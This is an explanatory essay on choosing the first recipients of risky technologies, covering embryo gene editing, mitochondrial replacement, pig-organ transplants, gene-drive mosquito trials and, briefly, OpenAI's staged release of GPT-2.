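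Parents who know an embryo has a terrible disease will rarely transfer it unedited. *Gene Editing, Identity and Benefit* illustrates why this matters with a couple who edit out Gilbert's syndrome, a mild condition, from the embryo that becomes their son Larry. Without editing, they would probably still have had Larry, but with the syndrome, so the editing benefits him. If the disease had been serious, they would probably have discarded the unedited embryo and tried another. Larry would then never have existed, so it is much less clear that editing made him better off. The claim that editing benefits the child therefore gets weaker as the disease gets more serious, whereas roughly the reverse is true when doctors treat a newborn.

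Take an embryo with Tay-Sachs disease, which destroys nerve cells and usually kills in early childhood. Suppose the child would have 3 good years without editing, and that a botched edit would leave a child with 30 good years.

- Compared with the same embryo unedited, the child has gained 27 years.
- Compared with a healthy embryo from the same parents, whose child would have had 75 good years, the parents have a child with 45 fewer.
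- Compared with having no child, there is no agreed way to put a figure on the difference.

Nobody has lost the 45 years in the second comparison, because the healthier child was never born. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. Visscher, Gyngell and colleagues (2025), in *Heritable polygenic editing*, reply that people should still consider the well-being of whoever comes to exist. They think the problem is at most a reason to give editing lower priority than treatments for people who already exist. That seems right. Parents who can choose between two embryos have a good reason to prefer the one likely to have the better life, even if neither child could later complain about the choice.

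If reviewers relied on the commission's definition alone, it would also permit risks that no sensible committee would approve. Suppose editing killed 95% of Tay-Sachs children at birth and gave the rest 75 good years. The average would be 0.05 × 75 = 3.75 years, which is still better than the 3 years without editing.

The commission's safety standards are far stricter. They require evidence that edited embryos don't have significantly more new genetic changes than comparable unedited ones, and are no more likely than embryos from ordinary IVF to have the wrong number of chromosomes. These standards compare editing with ordinary reproduction rather than with the disease. The commission also wanted heritable editing to be considerably safer than editing the body cells of an existing patient. If heritable editing isn't safe enough, parents can decide not to use it without leaving any patient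 untreated.

Even strict testing before pregnancy can miss a dangerous error, because editing can produce a mosaic embryo, in which only some cells carry a change. If 20% of an embryo's cells have the error and doctors remove five at random, they have about a 33% chance of missing it (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

### He Jiankui's healthy embryos

He Jiankui's experiment looks bad whichever baseline one uses. He recruited couples in which the man had HIV and the woman didn't, and tried to make their children resistant by disabling CCR5, a gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter cells. In November 2018 he announced the birth of twin girls, known as Lulu and Nana. One twin had changes in both copies of the gene, but the other had a change in only one, so she could still catch HIV.

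The embryos were healthy and didn't need editing to protect them from the father's infection, because He Jiankui was already offering to wash the sperm, a standard way to avoid passing on the virus. According to *An ethical pathway for gene editing* (Savulescu and Singer, 2019), he gave parents a choice between edited and unedited embryos, but it isn't clear that they understood editing was unnecessary. His package of free fertility treatment, insurance and expenses was worth up to 280,000 yuan, or about $40,000. Medical costs and compensation for any harm caused by the research were capped at 50,000 yuan, or about $7,000, less than a fifth of the package's maximum value.

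Savulescu thought the basic fault was the design, while many critics concentrated on consent or on the decision to edit embryos at all. In his view, the design repeated the mistake made in the Penn trial. The girls faced a risk of cancer and unintended mutations but got no direct benefit, since people can avoid HIV in many other ways, whereas an embryo with a lethal disease would at least have had a chance to live.

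That diagnosis is convincing in the twins' case, but it is less obvious that a lethal disease would have made the experiment acceptable. Savulescu himself thought it was too early to try editing in people, and one commenter on his essay pointed out that a secretive, one-off experiment would teach scientists little even if it put the right embryos at risk.

A Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison in 2019, and he has since been released.

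### From lethal diseases to common ones

Savulescu and Singer proposed an order for future uses, which BioEdge's *Singer and Savulescu back germline editing* quotes in full:

1. catastrophic single-gene disorders, such as Tay-Sachs disease;
2. severe single-gene disorders, such as Huntington's disease;
3. the genetic contribution to common diseases, such as diabetes and heart disease;
4. enhanced immunity, and perhaps slower ageing.

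Further ahead, they would accept editing to raise intelligence if it proved possible and safe and everyone had fair access to it.

The first two steps follow from Savulescu's ranking by expected harm. The third involves people with a raised risk of heart disease, most of whom don't know whether they will ever become ill, whereas someone with the genes for Tay-Sachs almost certainly will.

Visscher and colleagues modelled this third step and estimated that changing ten genetic variants could cut the lifetime risk of coronary artery disease from 6% to 0.1%. But among 100 people with edited genomes, about six would avoid the disease, and the other 94 would have taken the risk of editing for no benefit. More edits also increase the chance of a mistake. If each edit had a 1% chance of causing a harmful error, ten would have almost a 10% chance of causing at least one (1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.096).

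The model also assumes that scientists know which variants cause disease, but most variants identified so far are only associated with it. A variant that protects against one disease can raise the risk of another. Visscher and colleagues think editing on this scale may be about 30 years away. As one safeguard, they discuss copying only combinations of protective variants that some people already have. Researchers would then have some evidence of how the intended combination affects people, though an edit could still go wrong.

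### Couples with no other option

The 2020 commission took a different approach. It did not judge whether any country should permit heritable editing. If one did, the commission thought that the first uses should meet all of these criteria:

1. The disease is serious and caused by a single gene, which the commission defined as causing severe illness or early death.
2. Editing changes the faulty gene to a version that is common in the relevant population and known not to cause the disease.
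3. Doctors do not edit and transfer any embryo that lacks the disease-causing genes.
4. The parents have no way to have a genetically related child without the disease, or they have very poor options. The commission defined very poor options as an expected 25% or fewer unaffected embryos and at least one failed cycle of embryo testing.

He Jiankui's experiment would have failed all four criteria. The second criterion also guards against a problem that severity alone doesn't address, which is that researchers have no evidence of how a genetic sequence affects people if nobody has had it before.

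The National Academies report then sorts possible uses into six categories.

| Category | Which uses it covers | Could a first use qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| A | Serious single-gene disease that all of a couple's children would inherit | Yes |
| B | Serious single-gene disease that only some would inherit | In very few cases |
| C | Less serious single-gene conditions | No |
| D | Diseases influenced by many genes | No |
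| E | Other uses, including new or enhanced traits | No |
| F | Single-gene conditions that cause infertility | No |

Even a use that qualifies would have to wait, because the commission found in 2020 that nobody could yet edit human embryos reliably enough.

The third criterion explains much of the preference for category A. The main method edits a fertilised egg before doctors can easily test its genes. Two Tay-Sachs carriers with eight fertilised eggs would have, on average, six that don't need editing. If a team edited all eight, it would endanger those six needlessly, and it might not be able to tell afterwards which they were. In category A every egg has the disease genes, so none would be edited needlessly.

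The commission also ruled out editing to create a "saviour sibling", a child whose tissue would match that of a sick brother or sister. The editing would put such a child at risk for someone else's benefit.

### Tay-Sachs or cystic fibrosis

The commission and Savulescu would choose different first families. Tay-Sachs is recessive, so a child becomes ill only after inheriting a faulty copy of the gene from each parent. Two healthy carriers each pass on the faulty copy half the time, so a quarter of their embryos have the disease. If they have four embryos to test, the chance that all four are affected is only 0.4% (0.25⁴), so they can nearly always find an unaffected one, although it may not lead to a birth. The commission's fourth criterion therefore excludes them, even though their affected children would die very young.

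Cystic fibrosis, which damages the lungs and digestion, is also recessive. If both parents have the disease, neither has a working copy of the gene to pass on, so all their embryos are affected. Such couples meet the fourth criterion, although their child could live for decades with modern treatment.

Suppose editing kills 5% of children soon after birth and gives the rest 75 good years. Suppose also that an unedited child would have 3 good years with Tay-Sachs or 45 with cystic fibrosis.

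| What the parents do | Two Tay-Sachs carriers | Two parents with cystic fibrosis |
|---|---|---|
| Test embryos and transfer an unaffected one | 75 good years | Impossible |
| Transfer an affected embryo unedited | 3 | 45 |
| Edit an affected embryo and transfer it | 71.25 on average | 71.25 on average |

Measured against the second row, the expected harm of editing is 0.05 × 3 = 0.15 years for the Tay-Sachs child and 0.05 × 45 = 2.25 years for the child with cystic fibrosis, or 15 times as much. Savulescu and Singer's order rests on this comparison. But the Tay-Sachs carriers also have the option in the first row, choosing an unaffected embryo. If they edited instead, their child would have 3.75 fewer good years on average, and they would gain very little.

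The commission has the better answer for the Tay-Sachs couple. Savulescu's argument about the Penn trial concerned babies who were already ill and would die whether or not anybody enrolled them. An affected embryo in a clinic is in a different position if its parents are about to choose another one. Some couples object to discarding embryos and might see editing as a way to save one, but they also have reason to object to editing, because a team would have to discard many embryos while learning to do it safely.

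The cystic fibrosis couple's lack of alternatives gives them a strong reason to want editing, but it doesn't reduce what their child could lose. Better drugs would increase that loss. If treatment gave an unedited child 65 good years, editing would add only 6.25 on average, and it would be worse than leaving the embryo alone if the risk of death were above about 13% (10 ÷ 75 ≈ 0.13). The parents could also use a donor's egg or sperm. The commission doesn't count that as an alternative because the child wouldn't be genetically related to both parents, so its fourth criterion gives great weight to a parental wish that has no health benefit for the child.

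It would be easier to start with a disease that is lethal in childhood and leaves a couple no unaffected embryos, but this combination is almost impossible for recessive diseases. Both parents would need to have the disease, and people with a disease that kills in early childhood don't live to have children. The two principles therefore conflict for a biological reason, and better selection of patients won't resolve the conflict.

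Gene therapy may eventually lead to more couples who can have only affected embryos. Hunt (2026) points out in *New breakthroughs may bring us closer to gene-edited babies* that patients treated by editing their body cells can still pass on the disease. If two adults had survived spinal muscular atrophy because of an infusion in infancy, all their embryos would be affected. But their baby could probably have the same infusion after birth, so editing the embryo wouldn't be the only way to save the child.

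Within the commission's limits, reviewers could still rank the couples who qualify by how severely the disease would affect an unedited child. Sickle cell disease, beta-thalassaemia and Huntington's disease can also occur in category A.

### Parents who badly want to take part

Couples with no alternative will also find it hard to refuse. Malmqvist (2021), in *Clinical trials of germline gene editing*, argues that such trials would probably exploit their participants by exposing vulnerable people to substantial risks and burdens without clearly offering them enough in return. The woman has to go through IVF and a pregnancy that researchers will monitor closely. If a scan or test finds something wrong, she may have to decide whether to end the pregnancy.

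These parents differ somewhat from the parents of a dying newborn, since no child will die if they refuse. They also stand to get something they very much want. But a couple who have spent years trying for a baby may accept almost any risk, and most of that risk would fall on the child. Reviewers would need to decide whether the risk to the child was acceptable before approaching the parents.

Some of the people most interested in editing wouldn't be first under either principle. NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026) describes Nicole and Asaf Ezra, a New York couple who invested in an embryo-editing company and gave it three affected embryos for research. Nicole has familial adenomatous polyposis, an inherited condition causing bowel growths that can become cancerous. Surgeons removed most of her large intestine when she was 13. After several rounds of IVF,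 the couple had one embryo without the mutation, but the pregnancy ended in miscarriage.

With one affected parent, about half of the embryos should be free of the mutation, which is above the commission's limit of 25%. An affected child could also expect to live for decades, as Nicole, who is 38, has. The couple struggles to get enough healthy embryos and to carry a pregnancy to term. Editing might give them more embryos to choose from, but it can't prevent a miscarriage. The commission thought it was unclear whether editing would reduce the number of IVF cycles such couples need.

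### Mitochondrial replacement

Mitochondrial disease comes closer to satisfying both principles. Mitochondria supply cells with energy and have a small amount of their own DNA, which children inherit from their mothers. A woman may be healthy because only some of her mitochondria are faulty, but her child may inherit many more and die in infancy. If nearly all her eggs have high levels of faulty DNA, embryo testing can't help her.

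In one form of mitochondrial replacement, doctors move both parents' nuclear DNA from the mother's fertilised egg into a donor's fertilised egg whose own nuclear DNA they have removed. The child has the parents' nuclear genes and almost entirely the donor's mitochondria. Britain legalised this in 2015. Its fertility regulator licenses the clinic, then decides on each patient separately, and allows the procedure only if embryo testing is very unlikely to work.

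In 2016 a committee of the US National Academies recommended starting mitochondrial replacement with male embryos. Men don't normally pass on their mitochondria, so any harm would end with the first child. In the earlier example of an inherited error that causes a loss of two years per generation, this rule would prevent any loss after the first generation.

But a male-only rule has disadvantages. A woman with two usable embryos has a 25% chance that neither is male, so she might go through IVF for nothing. Researchers would also learn nothing about effects on the next generation, however long they waited. When they later allowed girls, those girls would be the first recipients who could pass the change on to their children. Even so, the rule seems a sensible first step, because researchers could look for serious harm in the boys before putting any descendants at risk.

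Britain didn't limit mitochondrial donation to male embryos. In July 2025, doctors in Newcastle reported that seven women had given birth to eight children after the procedure, four girls and four boys. All the children were developing normally at the time. Some had no detectable faulty mitochondrial DNA in their blood, and the highest level was 16%, well below the level that usually causes disease. The level can rise or fall between mother and child, so the girls may have to consider the risk of passing on disease if they want children.

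The eight children included one pair of identical twins, so they came from seven embryos. Even if none of the seven had led to serious harm, the 95% upper limit on the risk of such harm would be about 35%. That is weak evidence of safety, but these families had few alternatives, and the regulator had judged each case before treatment started.

The male-only rule wouldn't stop edits to nuclear genes from being inherited, because sons and daughters both pass on nuclear DNA. Researchers could ask the first edited people to have their own embryos tested, or not to have children, but they couldn't fairly make either a condition of being born.

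### Asking who before asking whether

Some critics consider this ranking a mistake. The philosopher Françoise Baylis argues that people must decide whether to edit embryos at all before they discuss how to do it. When experts debate which family should go first, they may give the impression that the editing will go ahead. The worry has some basis, because at the Hong Kong summit where He Jiankui presented his work, the organisers called for a pathway towards clinical use.

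Cwik (2021), in *Gene Editing*, replies that nobody can sensibly decide whether to allow heritable editing without some idea of what responsible use would look like. A person might reject editing for healthy embryos but accept it for a couple with no other option, so a government would learn very little from a single vote on "editing". Houtman, Geuverink and colleagues (2023), in *“What if” should precede “whether” and “how” in the social conversation*, would start even earlier, by asking the public to imagine several futures in which people use the technology.

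Cwik is right that the questions depend on each other. The answer to who should go first can be "nobody". If only a few couples qualify, and most of them could use a donor or wait for a better treatment, the case for starting at all is weaker. Someone who began by considering the hundreds of millions of people affected by genetic disease might never notice this.

But finding an acceptable first family doesn't settle which later uses should be allowed. Savulescu and Singer's order starts with dying children and ends with slower ageing, and a voter could support the first step while opposing the last. The commission would require a separate decision before each new kind of use, and extensive public discussion before the first. That is reasonable in principle, but whether a country would stop after category A, with clinics and customers already in place, is a political judgement that can't be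 made from medical criteria.

### Companies, bans and clinics abroad

The technology has improved since He's experiment. He used CRISPR-Cas9, which cuts both strands of DNA and has caused large unintended changes in human embryos, possibly including the loss of whole chromosomes. Hunt reports that two studies published in 2026 edited human embryos much more precisely with base editing, the method used to treat KJ Muldoon. Amander Clark, a biologist at UCLA who wasn't involved, said that six years earlier she had thought editing embryos was "a non-starter". Scientists still see major obstacles to safely editing embryos that could become babies.

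Several American companies have started work anyway. Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* lists three that were considering embryo editing in 2025: Bootstrap Bio, Manhattan Genomics and Preventive. Manhattan Genomics shut down in March 2026 after a dispute between its founders, and one of them, Cathy Tie, started Origin Genomics. NPR reported that Origin was testing its gene-editing tools on stem cells from donated embryos, which Tie described as the very first step. She hopes to gather enough data to persuade Congress to lift the ban that keeps the Food and Drug Administration from considering trials of edited embryos.

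Tie says the technology could help hundreds of millions of people, and lists Huntington's disease, cystic fibrosis, hereditary cancers and Tay-Sachs. But most couples at risk of passing on these diseases can already use embryo testing, so her claim is a poor guide to who needs the technology. The gene-editing researcher Fyodor Urnov told NPR he thinks such companies are really interested in improving babies. Tie denies this and says her only aim is to help people have healthy children.

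In May 2025 three organisations representing gene and cell therapy researchers and companies called for a ten-year international moratorium on heritable editing. About 70 countries already prohibit it. Laws can't stop every determined clinic, and the legal scholar Alta Charo told NPR that she fears "genome-editing tourism". If that happened, the first families would be those who could afford the trip and the procedure, whatever their embryos' prospects, and there might be no follow-up of the children.

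A moratorium would be hard on some couples, who might be too old to have children by the time it ended. But waiting is much less dangerous here than it was for boys with SCID-X1, who could die while researchers looked for late cancers. Scientists can keep studying embryos in the laboratory during the moratorium, and couples who miss their chance can still adopt or use a donor.

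## First uses whose risks spread to other people and places

A couple who edit an embryo put their own descendants at risk. A man who accepts a pig's kidney could also endanger his neighbours if the organ carries an infection that spreads, and a village that accepts mosquitoes with a self-spreading gene could change the mosquitoes in the next country. In such cases, whoever chooses the first recipients has to consider who else could be affected, as well as what the recipients would lose, whether they agree and what researchers would learn from them.

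### Infections from pig organs

Surgeons have turned to pig organs because human organs are scarce. About 90,000 Americans are on the waiting list for a kidney, and an average of 12 people a day die waiting, according to HealthDay's *'I'm Amazed Every Day'* (2026). Companies edit the pigs' genes so that the human immune system doesn't destroy the organ immediately, and recipients take strong drugs to suppress the remaining immune response.

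Those drugs also help pig viruses survive in a human body. The review *Kidney xenotransplantation* describes the main fear as spread from the patient to the public, which is unlikely but could in principle cause an epidemic. The viruses vary considerably in how much they threaten other people.

- Hepatitis E and swine influenza can infect humans, but breeders can keep them out with closed herds and regular testing.
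- Porcine endogenous retroviruses (PERVs) are written into the DNA of every pig, so clean housing doesn't remove them. They have infected some human cells in the laboratory, but nobody has found an infected recipient.
- Porcine cytomegalovirus doesn't infect human cells, but it can ruin the transplanted organ.

*Global Consultation for Clinical Xenotransplantation* (Hawthorne, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) sets out the views of about 40 specialists from 14 countries. They think porcine cytomegalovirus probably shortened the life of at least one pig heart transplanted into a person.

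The choice of pig may protect the public more than the choice of patient. One supplier, eGenesis, makes 69 edits to its pigs' genes, and ynet's *הייתי מוכנה לנסות כל דבר* (2026) reports that 59 of those edits disable porcine endogenous retroviruses (PERVs). Its competitor United Therapeutics uses one kind of pig with ten edits and another with one, and describes all of these edits as ways to prevent rejection or control the organ's growth. If PERVs turn out to be dangerous, people who receive United Therapeutics' organs will pose more risk to others, however carefully doctors choose them.

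Recipients agree to lifelong monitoring because an infection might cause no symptoms for years, as HIV does. Doctors store blood from before the transplant for comparison. They also have to confirm any positive PERV test, since pig cells in the recipient's blood can cause a false positive.

Bill Stewart, an athletic trainer who received a pig kidney in June 2025, reasoned that "worst case scenario, they can always take it out" (CBS News' *Pig kidney transplant success leads to new clinical trial* (2025)). But removing the kidney would not remove an infection it had already passed on. Monitoring is therefore hard to reconcile with a participant's right to withdraw, since doctors can hardly force someone to give blood for 30 years. Instead, they look for recipients who seem likely to keep their promise to continue monitoring. Hawthorne and colleagues want trials to pay for travel and provide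 home sampling kits, so that choosing recipients this way doesn't exclude everyone who lives far from a hospital.

### From brain-dead bodies to people who go home

In 2021 surgeons in New York connected pig kidneys to two brain-dead people and watched them for 54 hours (*Xeno kidney*). A later pig kidney, transplanted together with tissue from the pig's thymus, worked for 61 days in another brain-dead body (*Porcine xenotransplantation in the clinical era*). The transplants could not harm these recipients. The recipients also stayed in one room with a few staff, so an infection would have been fairly easy to contain.

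Living recipients came next, and the first of them were very ill. The table gives the main American cases.

| Recipient | Health at the time | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Man in Maryland, heart, January 2022 | On a machine doing the work of his heart and lungs | The heart worked for seven weeks, and he died about two months after surgery |
| Richard Slayman, kidney, March 2024 | Kidney failure and severe heart disease | He died on day 52 with the kidney working |
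| Woman of 53 in New York, kidney, 2024 | Kidney failure | Surgeons removed the kidney after 130 days |
| Tim Andrews, kidney, January 2025 | Kidney failure caused by diabetes | The kidney lasted 271 days, and he later received a human one |
| Bill Stewart, kidney, June 2025 | Kidney failure, otherwise well | The kidney lasted about eight months, and he later received a human one |
| Molly Falco, kidney, November 2025 | Kidney failure | The kidney was still working after a year |
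| Two people in Boston, kidneys, 2026 | Kidney failure | Both kidneys were still working in November 2026 |

Doctors learned less from the sickest patients than they had hoped. The man in Maryland was close to death before the operation, his new heart carried porcine cytomegalovirus, and he received blood products that may have contained antibodies against pig tissue. Any of these could have contributed to his death. Hindustan Times' *Pig kidney kept man off dialysis for 9 months* reports that Slayman's autopsy found severe coronary artery disease and no evident rejection, so doctors can't tell from his case how long the kidney would have lasted.

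In another early case, surgeons gave an unstable patient with advanced heart failure both a mechanical heart pump and a pig kidney with thymus tissue. The kidney failed. Hawthorne and colleagues now warn against combining such extreme risks in a first trial.

Suppose six people receive pig kidneys, and each has a 50% chance of dying of an unrelated cause within a year. On average, only three will live long enough to show whether the kidney can last that long. The trial will then have exposed all six, and the people around them, to the transplant's risks while getting long-term results from only about three recipients.

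Two of the healthier recipients lost their pig kidneys after doctors reduced the drugs that suppressed their immune systems, a problem the sicker recipients hadn't lived long enough to have. The New York woman's doctors reduced her drugs because she had developed an infection, and her health then worsened until they removed the kidney (*The use of transgenic animals for xenotransplantation*). Daily Tribune's *Pig Kidney Bridge to Human Transplant Marks Medical First* (2026) reports that Andrews's doctors cut his drugs after about six months, and that inflammation and damage to small blood vessels eventually destroyed the organ. Researchers found no sign that he had caught anything from the pig, and the human kidney he later received worked immediately.

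Healthier recipients can teach doctors the most about the organ, but they also meet the most people, which makes any infection much harder to contain. Falco drives, sees her friends and plans to fly to Colorado for Christmas. If she were carrying an infection, she would have had a year to pass it on, whereas the first brain-dead recipients had 54 hours in hospital.

The formal trials partly account for this. United Therapeutics began one kidney trial in 2025 and a second, using the kidney with thymus tissue, in November 2026. In each, doctors wait 12 weeks between the first and second transplants, and an independent committee reviews the first six before the trial can expand. In its heart trial, United Therapeutics must show the FDA at least 12 weeks of results from the first recipient before treating a second. eGenesis expects to start a trial in early 2027 with 33 people aged 50 to 70 who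 are waiting for a human kidney (eGenesis (2026)).

A twelve-week gap is long enough to notice a violent rejection, but it would have ended before the kidneys failed in the New York woman, Andrews and Stewart. It would also be too short to reveal a virus that takes years to cause illness.

### Must the need be life-saving?

International guidance used to limit these trials to people with no adequately effective alternative. One can defend that rule as a protection for the public. The recipient's neighbours don't benefit from the operation and haven't agreed to the risk, so perhaps only saving a life justifies imposing it on them.

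Hawthorne and colleagues now accept a wider group of patients, including people who could live on dialysis for some time but will probably die before a human kidney arrives. Andrews had an estimated 9% chance of getting a human kidney within five years, and a more than 40% chance of dying or losing his place on the list. *A data-driven analysis of patient selection for xenotransplant human clinical trials* cites similar odds for patients aged 55 to 65 with blood group O in some American states. These patients still need a transplant to survive, but within years instead of days.

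Choosing recipients by need doesn't make a virus any less dangerous. Suppose an outbreak would kill 100,000 people (an invented figure).

| Chance that one transplant starts the outbreak | Expected deaths among the public |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.1 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.0001 |

Saving one patient wouldn't come close to justifying the operation in the first row, but even a few years without dialysis probably would in the last. The recipient's need determines whether the operation is justified only somewhere between those rows, and nobody knows which row is closest to the truth. Finding no infections in a few dozen recipients can't rule out a rare one, let alone show how far it would spread.

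While the public risk remains unknown, it seems reasonable to require a serious need, so that taking the risk at least brings an important benefit. But this rule can't replace clean pigs and monitoring. It also matters whether safer methods could meet the same need. Adam Negri, a bioethicist at the University of Western Ontario, has pointed out that signing up more organ donors and encouraging living donation would probably be far cheaper. Neither carries a risk of infection from pigs.

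### How a gene drive spreads

A gene drive is meant to spread, whereas a pig virus would reach the public by accident. The drive passes to nearly all of an animal's offspring, instead of the usual half or so, because it makes the cell cut the matching chromosome and repair the cut by copying in the drive.

Target Malaria, a research consortium based at Imperial College London and the University of Oxford, has built a gene drive that disrupts the doublesex gene in malaria mosquitoes. Females with one copy of the drive can breed and pass it on, but those with two copies are sterile. The drive spreads at first because few females have two copies. As it becomes common, more females are sterile and the population shrinks. NewsGhana's *Gene-Modified Males Could Collapse Malaria Mosquito Populations* describes this happening in large laboratory cages.

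A simple model shows how fast a drive can move. Let *q* be the share of gene copies that carry the drive. If mosquitoes mate at random, a fertilised egg has no copy with probability (1 − *q*)². If copying is perfect, every mosquito with at least one copy passes the drive to all its offspring, so the share in the next generation is 1 − (1 − *q*)². After *n* generations it is:

1 − (1 − *q*)^(2ⁿ)

The share rises from 1 in 1,000 to 64% after ten generations and 98% after twelve. An ordinary gene with no effect on survival would stay at about 1 in 1,000. The model ignores sterility and resistant mosquitoes, which would both slow the drive, but a mosquito generation takes only a few weeks.

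Recall may be impossible for the same reason. Even if researchers could kill 99 of every 100 carriers and no other mosquitoes, a rare drive would recover in about seven generations, since its share roughly doubles each generation. Scientists have proposed releasing a second drive to overwrite the first, but that would be another untested release and would leave modified mosquitoes in the wild.

### From the cage to the field

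Researchers therefore want to learn as much as possible from insects that can't spread a gene for long. The proposed order is roughly this:

1. They study the drive in small cages, then in large indoor enclosures, and use computer models to predict how it would spread.
2. They release sterile males without a drive, which leave no offspring.
3. They release fertile males without a drive whose modification fades over several generations. Scientists in Uganda are studying one such strain, which produces mostly sons, in a contained laboratory.
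4. They release a drive at a small, isolated site.
5. They release it more widely.

UA.News' *African countries seek control over gene drive decisions* reports that nobody has reached the fourth step anywhere and that Target Malaria hopes to run field trials by 2030.

The second and third steps can show how far modified males fly, how long they live outdoors and whether the monitoring works, but not how a drive behaves in a wild population. The fourth step is therefore still a large jump, however patiently researchers work through the earlier ones. Until that step, researchers can end the experiment by releasing no more insects.

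### Choosing the first site

*Selection of sites for field trials of genetically engineered mosquitoes* starts with every island associated with Africa and applies criteria including the presence of the right mosquito, isolation, size and terrain. Once the interests of the people who live there are added, the criteria don't fit together very well.

| What a first site needs | Why | Where it causes trouble |
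|---|---|---|
| Isolation | It keeps the drive in and outside mosquitoes out | Isolated places can be hard to reach and unlike the mainland |
| Plenty of malaria | Residents stand to gain, and researchers can see an effect on disease | Small, isolated places have few cases |
| Few kinds of malaria mosquito | Researchers can tell what the drive did | Places with the greatest need may have several |
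| Monitoring and trained local staff | Someone has to notice if the drive escapes | A remote island may have no laboratory |
| Agreement | Residents will live with the result | Neighbours within the drive's reach may refuse |

The conflict was already apparent in 2004, when the study *Population genetic structure of Anopheles gambiae mosquitoes on Lake Victoria islands* described the ideal site as an inhabited island with active malaria and complete genetic isolation, and warned that it might be "extremely difficult to find".

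Suppose an island of 5,000 people averages five malaria deaths a year and has only two in the year after a gene drive release. Even if the drive had done nothing, there would be about a 12% chance of two deaths or fewer, so the drop is weak evidence that it worked. Researchers could get an answer sooner by counting mosquitoes and infections, although fewer mosquitoes don't guarantee fewer deaths. A mainland district with 500 deaths a year would give a much clearer answer and has far more people to save, but the drive could spread beyond it in any direction.

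Mosquitoes released on an island can still leave it in boats and planes, and some may ride high-altitude winds. *Pathway to Deployment of Gene Drive Mosquitoes as a Potential Biocontrol Tool* concluded in 2018 that neither islands nor mainland sites could guarantee confinement, and recommended no particular location. *Considerations for first field trials of low-threshold gene drive* says that a drive may perform differently on an island because so few outside mosquitoes arrive. It suggests islands in Lake Victoria as a compromise, since their ecology is closer to the mainland's.

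A 2026 study in Uganda, *Assessing the population genetic structure and demographic history of Anopheles gambiae*, also favours lake islands. The islands are easy to reach, and their smaller mosquito populations would need a smaller release. But mosquitoes from the mainland could reinvade, so carriers could presumably fly to the mainland too.

Isolation still helps because it gives people time to notice problems. But if a gene drive has a 2% chance of escaping each year, its chance of escaping within ten years is about 18% (1 − 0.98¹⁰). At those odds, people on the mainland are possible first recipients too, and asking only the islanders would leave out most of the possible recipients.

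### Burkina Faso changes its mind

Target Malaria began working in Burkina Faso in 2012. In 2019 it released sterile male mosquitoes without a gene drive there, the first genetically modified mosquitoes released in Africa. The country had a strong reason to be interested in the work, since malaria killed more than 16,000 people there in 2023.

In August 2025 the government ordered the project to stop, sealed the buildings that held the modified mosquitoes and said it would destroy the remaining samples (Pulselive Kenya's *Why Burkina Faso has shut down Bill Gates-backed anti-malaria project*). UA.News reports that its reasons were biosafety, limited impact and scientific sovereignty. A coalition of local groups had campaigned against the project for years. Critics objected that the mosquito eggs came from European laboratories, and some called the work neo-colonial. Target Malaria replied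 that it had obtained every permit and obeyed national law.

It is hard to know whose decision this was. The country's military leader, Ibrahim Traoré, seized power in 2022, and his government has also expelled several foreign organisations. People in villages with a lot of malaria might have voted differently or agreed with the coalition. Neither a national agency's permit nor a military government's ban shows that residents agree.

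The halt worked because of the order in which Target Malaria had released its mosquitoes. The males it released in 2019 were sterile, so they left no descendants. Days before the halt it had also released fertile males, but they carried no gene drive, so their modification should fade over several generations. If the project had already released a gene drive, the government could still have stopped the work but could not have removed the gene from the country's mosquitoes. The government of the day can approve a reversible project, but later governments could not undo a gene drive, so it needs support that is likely to outlast the current government.

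### Agreement without everyone's consent

Unlike a patient offered a pig kidney, a villager can't individually refuse a release of gene-drive mosquitoes. If a village of 1,000 people needed unanimous consent, and each person independently had a 1% chance of objecting, the chance that everyone would agree would be about 1 in 23,000 (0.99¹⁰⁰⁰). Requiring every person's consent would in effect ban gene drives, and the people who wanted one would go on getting malaria.

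Pig transplants raise a smaller version of this problem, since the recipient's partner may fear infection. Hawthorne and colleagues oppose requiring a partner's consent for surgery, because it would hand a patient's decision to someone else. They would instead give close contacts clear information about risks and symptoms. That seems right, because if the danger were great enough for a partner to need a veto, strangers on the bus would need one too, and nobody can ask them. Regulators therefore have to keep the risk low enough that no bystander needs a veto. The partner should still be told about the risk before the operation and get free tests and treatment afterwards.

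Releasing a gene drive requires the agreement of several groups. Residents of the first site should have the right to refuse, even if their national government is in favour, because they face the earliest risks. But they can't consent on behalf of the district next door, so the government must also agree, as must any neighbouring country that the drive could plausibly reach. Ifedayo Adetifa, who used to run Nigeria's disease control agency, argues that African countries should assess the evidence for themselves, own the data and make the final decision.

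This would be slow, and people could die because of the delay. Malaria killed about 610,000 people worldwide in 2024, most of them in Africa. If a gene drive would prevent many such deaths, one neighbouring country's refusal could allow them to continue. But nobody yet knows whether it would, and a badly received first release could turn several countries against the technology at once.

Villagers who are outvoted on a gene drive may have no second chance, whereas those outvoted on insecticide spraying can campaign to end it next year. That is a good reason to require much more than a bare majority and to hold a second vote after people have seen the results from sterile males. Objectors should have a hearing while the plan can still change, and they should get a reasoned answer.

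They should also be able to refuse mosquito traps in their homes, blood tests, and anything else that can be refused, without losing bed nets or medical care. If the release harms them, they shouldn't have to prove that a particular mosquito caused the harm or that a scientist was careless. The sponsors should put compensation money under independent control before the release, because a consortium that depends on grants may no longer exist by the time harm appears.

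## How risky AI capabilities have been released in stages

Once people have downloaded an AI model, nobody can recall it, just as nobody can recall a gene drive once mosquitoes are breeding with it. A model is mostly a file of numbers, called weights, that its developer sets through training. Anyone with the file can run the model, copy it or retrain it to behave differently. Developers who worry about what a model could do therefore have to decide who gets access first, and whether those users get the file or can only send requests to computers that the developer controls.

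In 2019 OpenAI, which later made ChatGPT, tried releasing the file in steps. Its model GPT-2 continued whatever text a user gave it. OpenAI feared that people would use it to write false news stories, impersonate others or produce spam in bulk, so it began with a much smaller and clumsier version:

1. In February it published a version with 124 million weights.
2. In May it published one with 355 million.
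3. In August it published one with 774 million.
4. In November it published the full version, with 1.5 billion.

Between steps, OpenAI looked for misuse and gave the larger versions to university researchers to study. A team at Cornell asked people how credible they found the text each version wrote. The full version scored 6.91 out of 10 and the next largest 6.72, so the last step made the text only slightly more convincing. When OpenAI published the full version, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

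That was fairly weak evidence of safety, since people who download a model don't have to tell anyone what they do with it. Two computer scientists from Brown University had also published their own copy of the full version in August, so by November OpenAI was holding back something others could already get.

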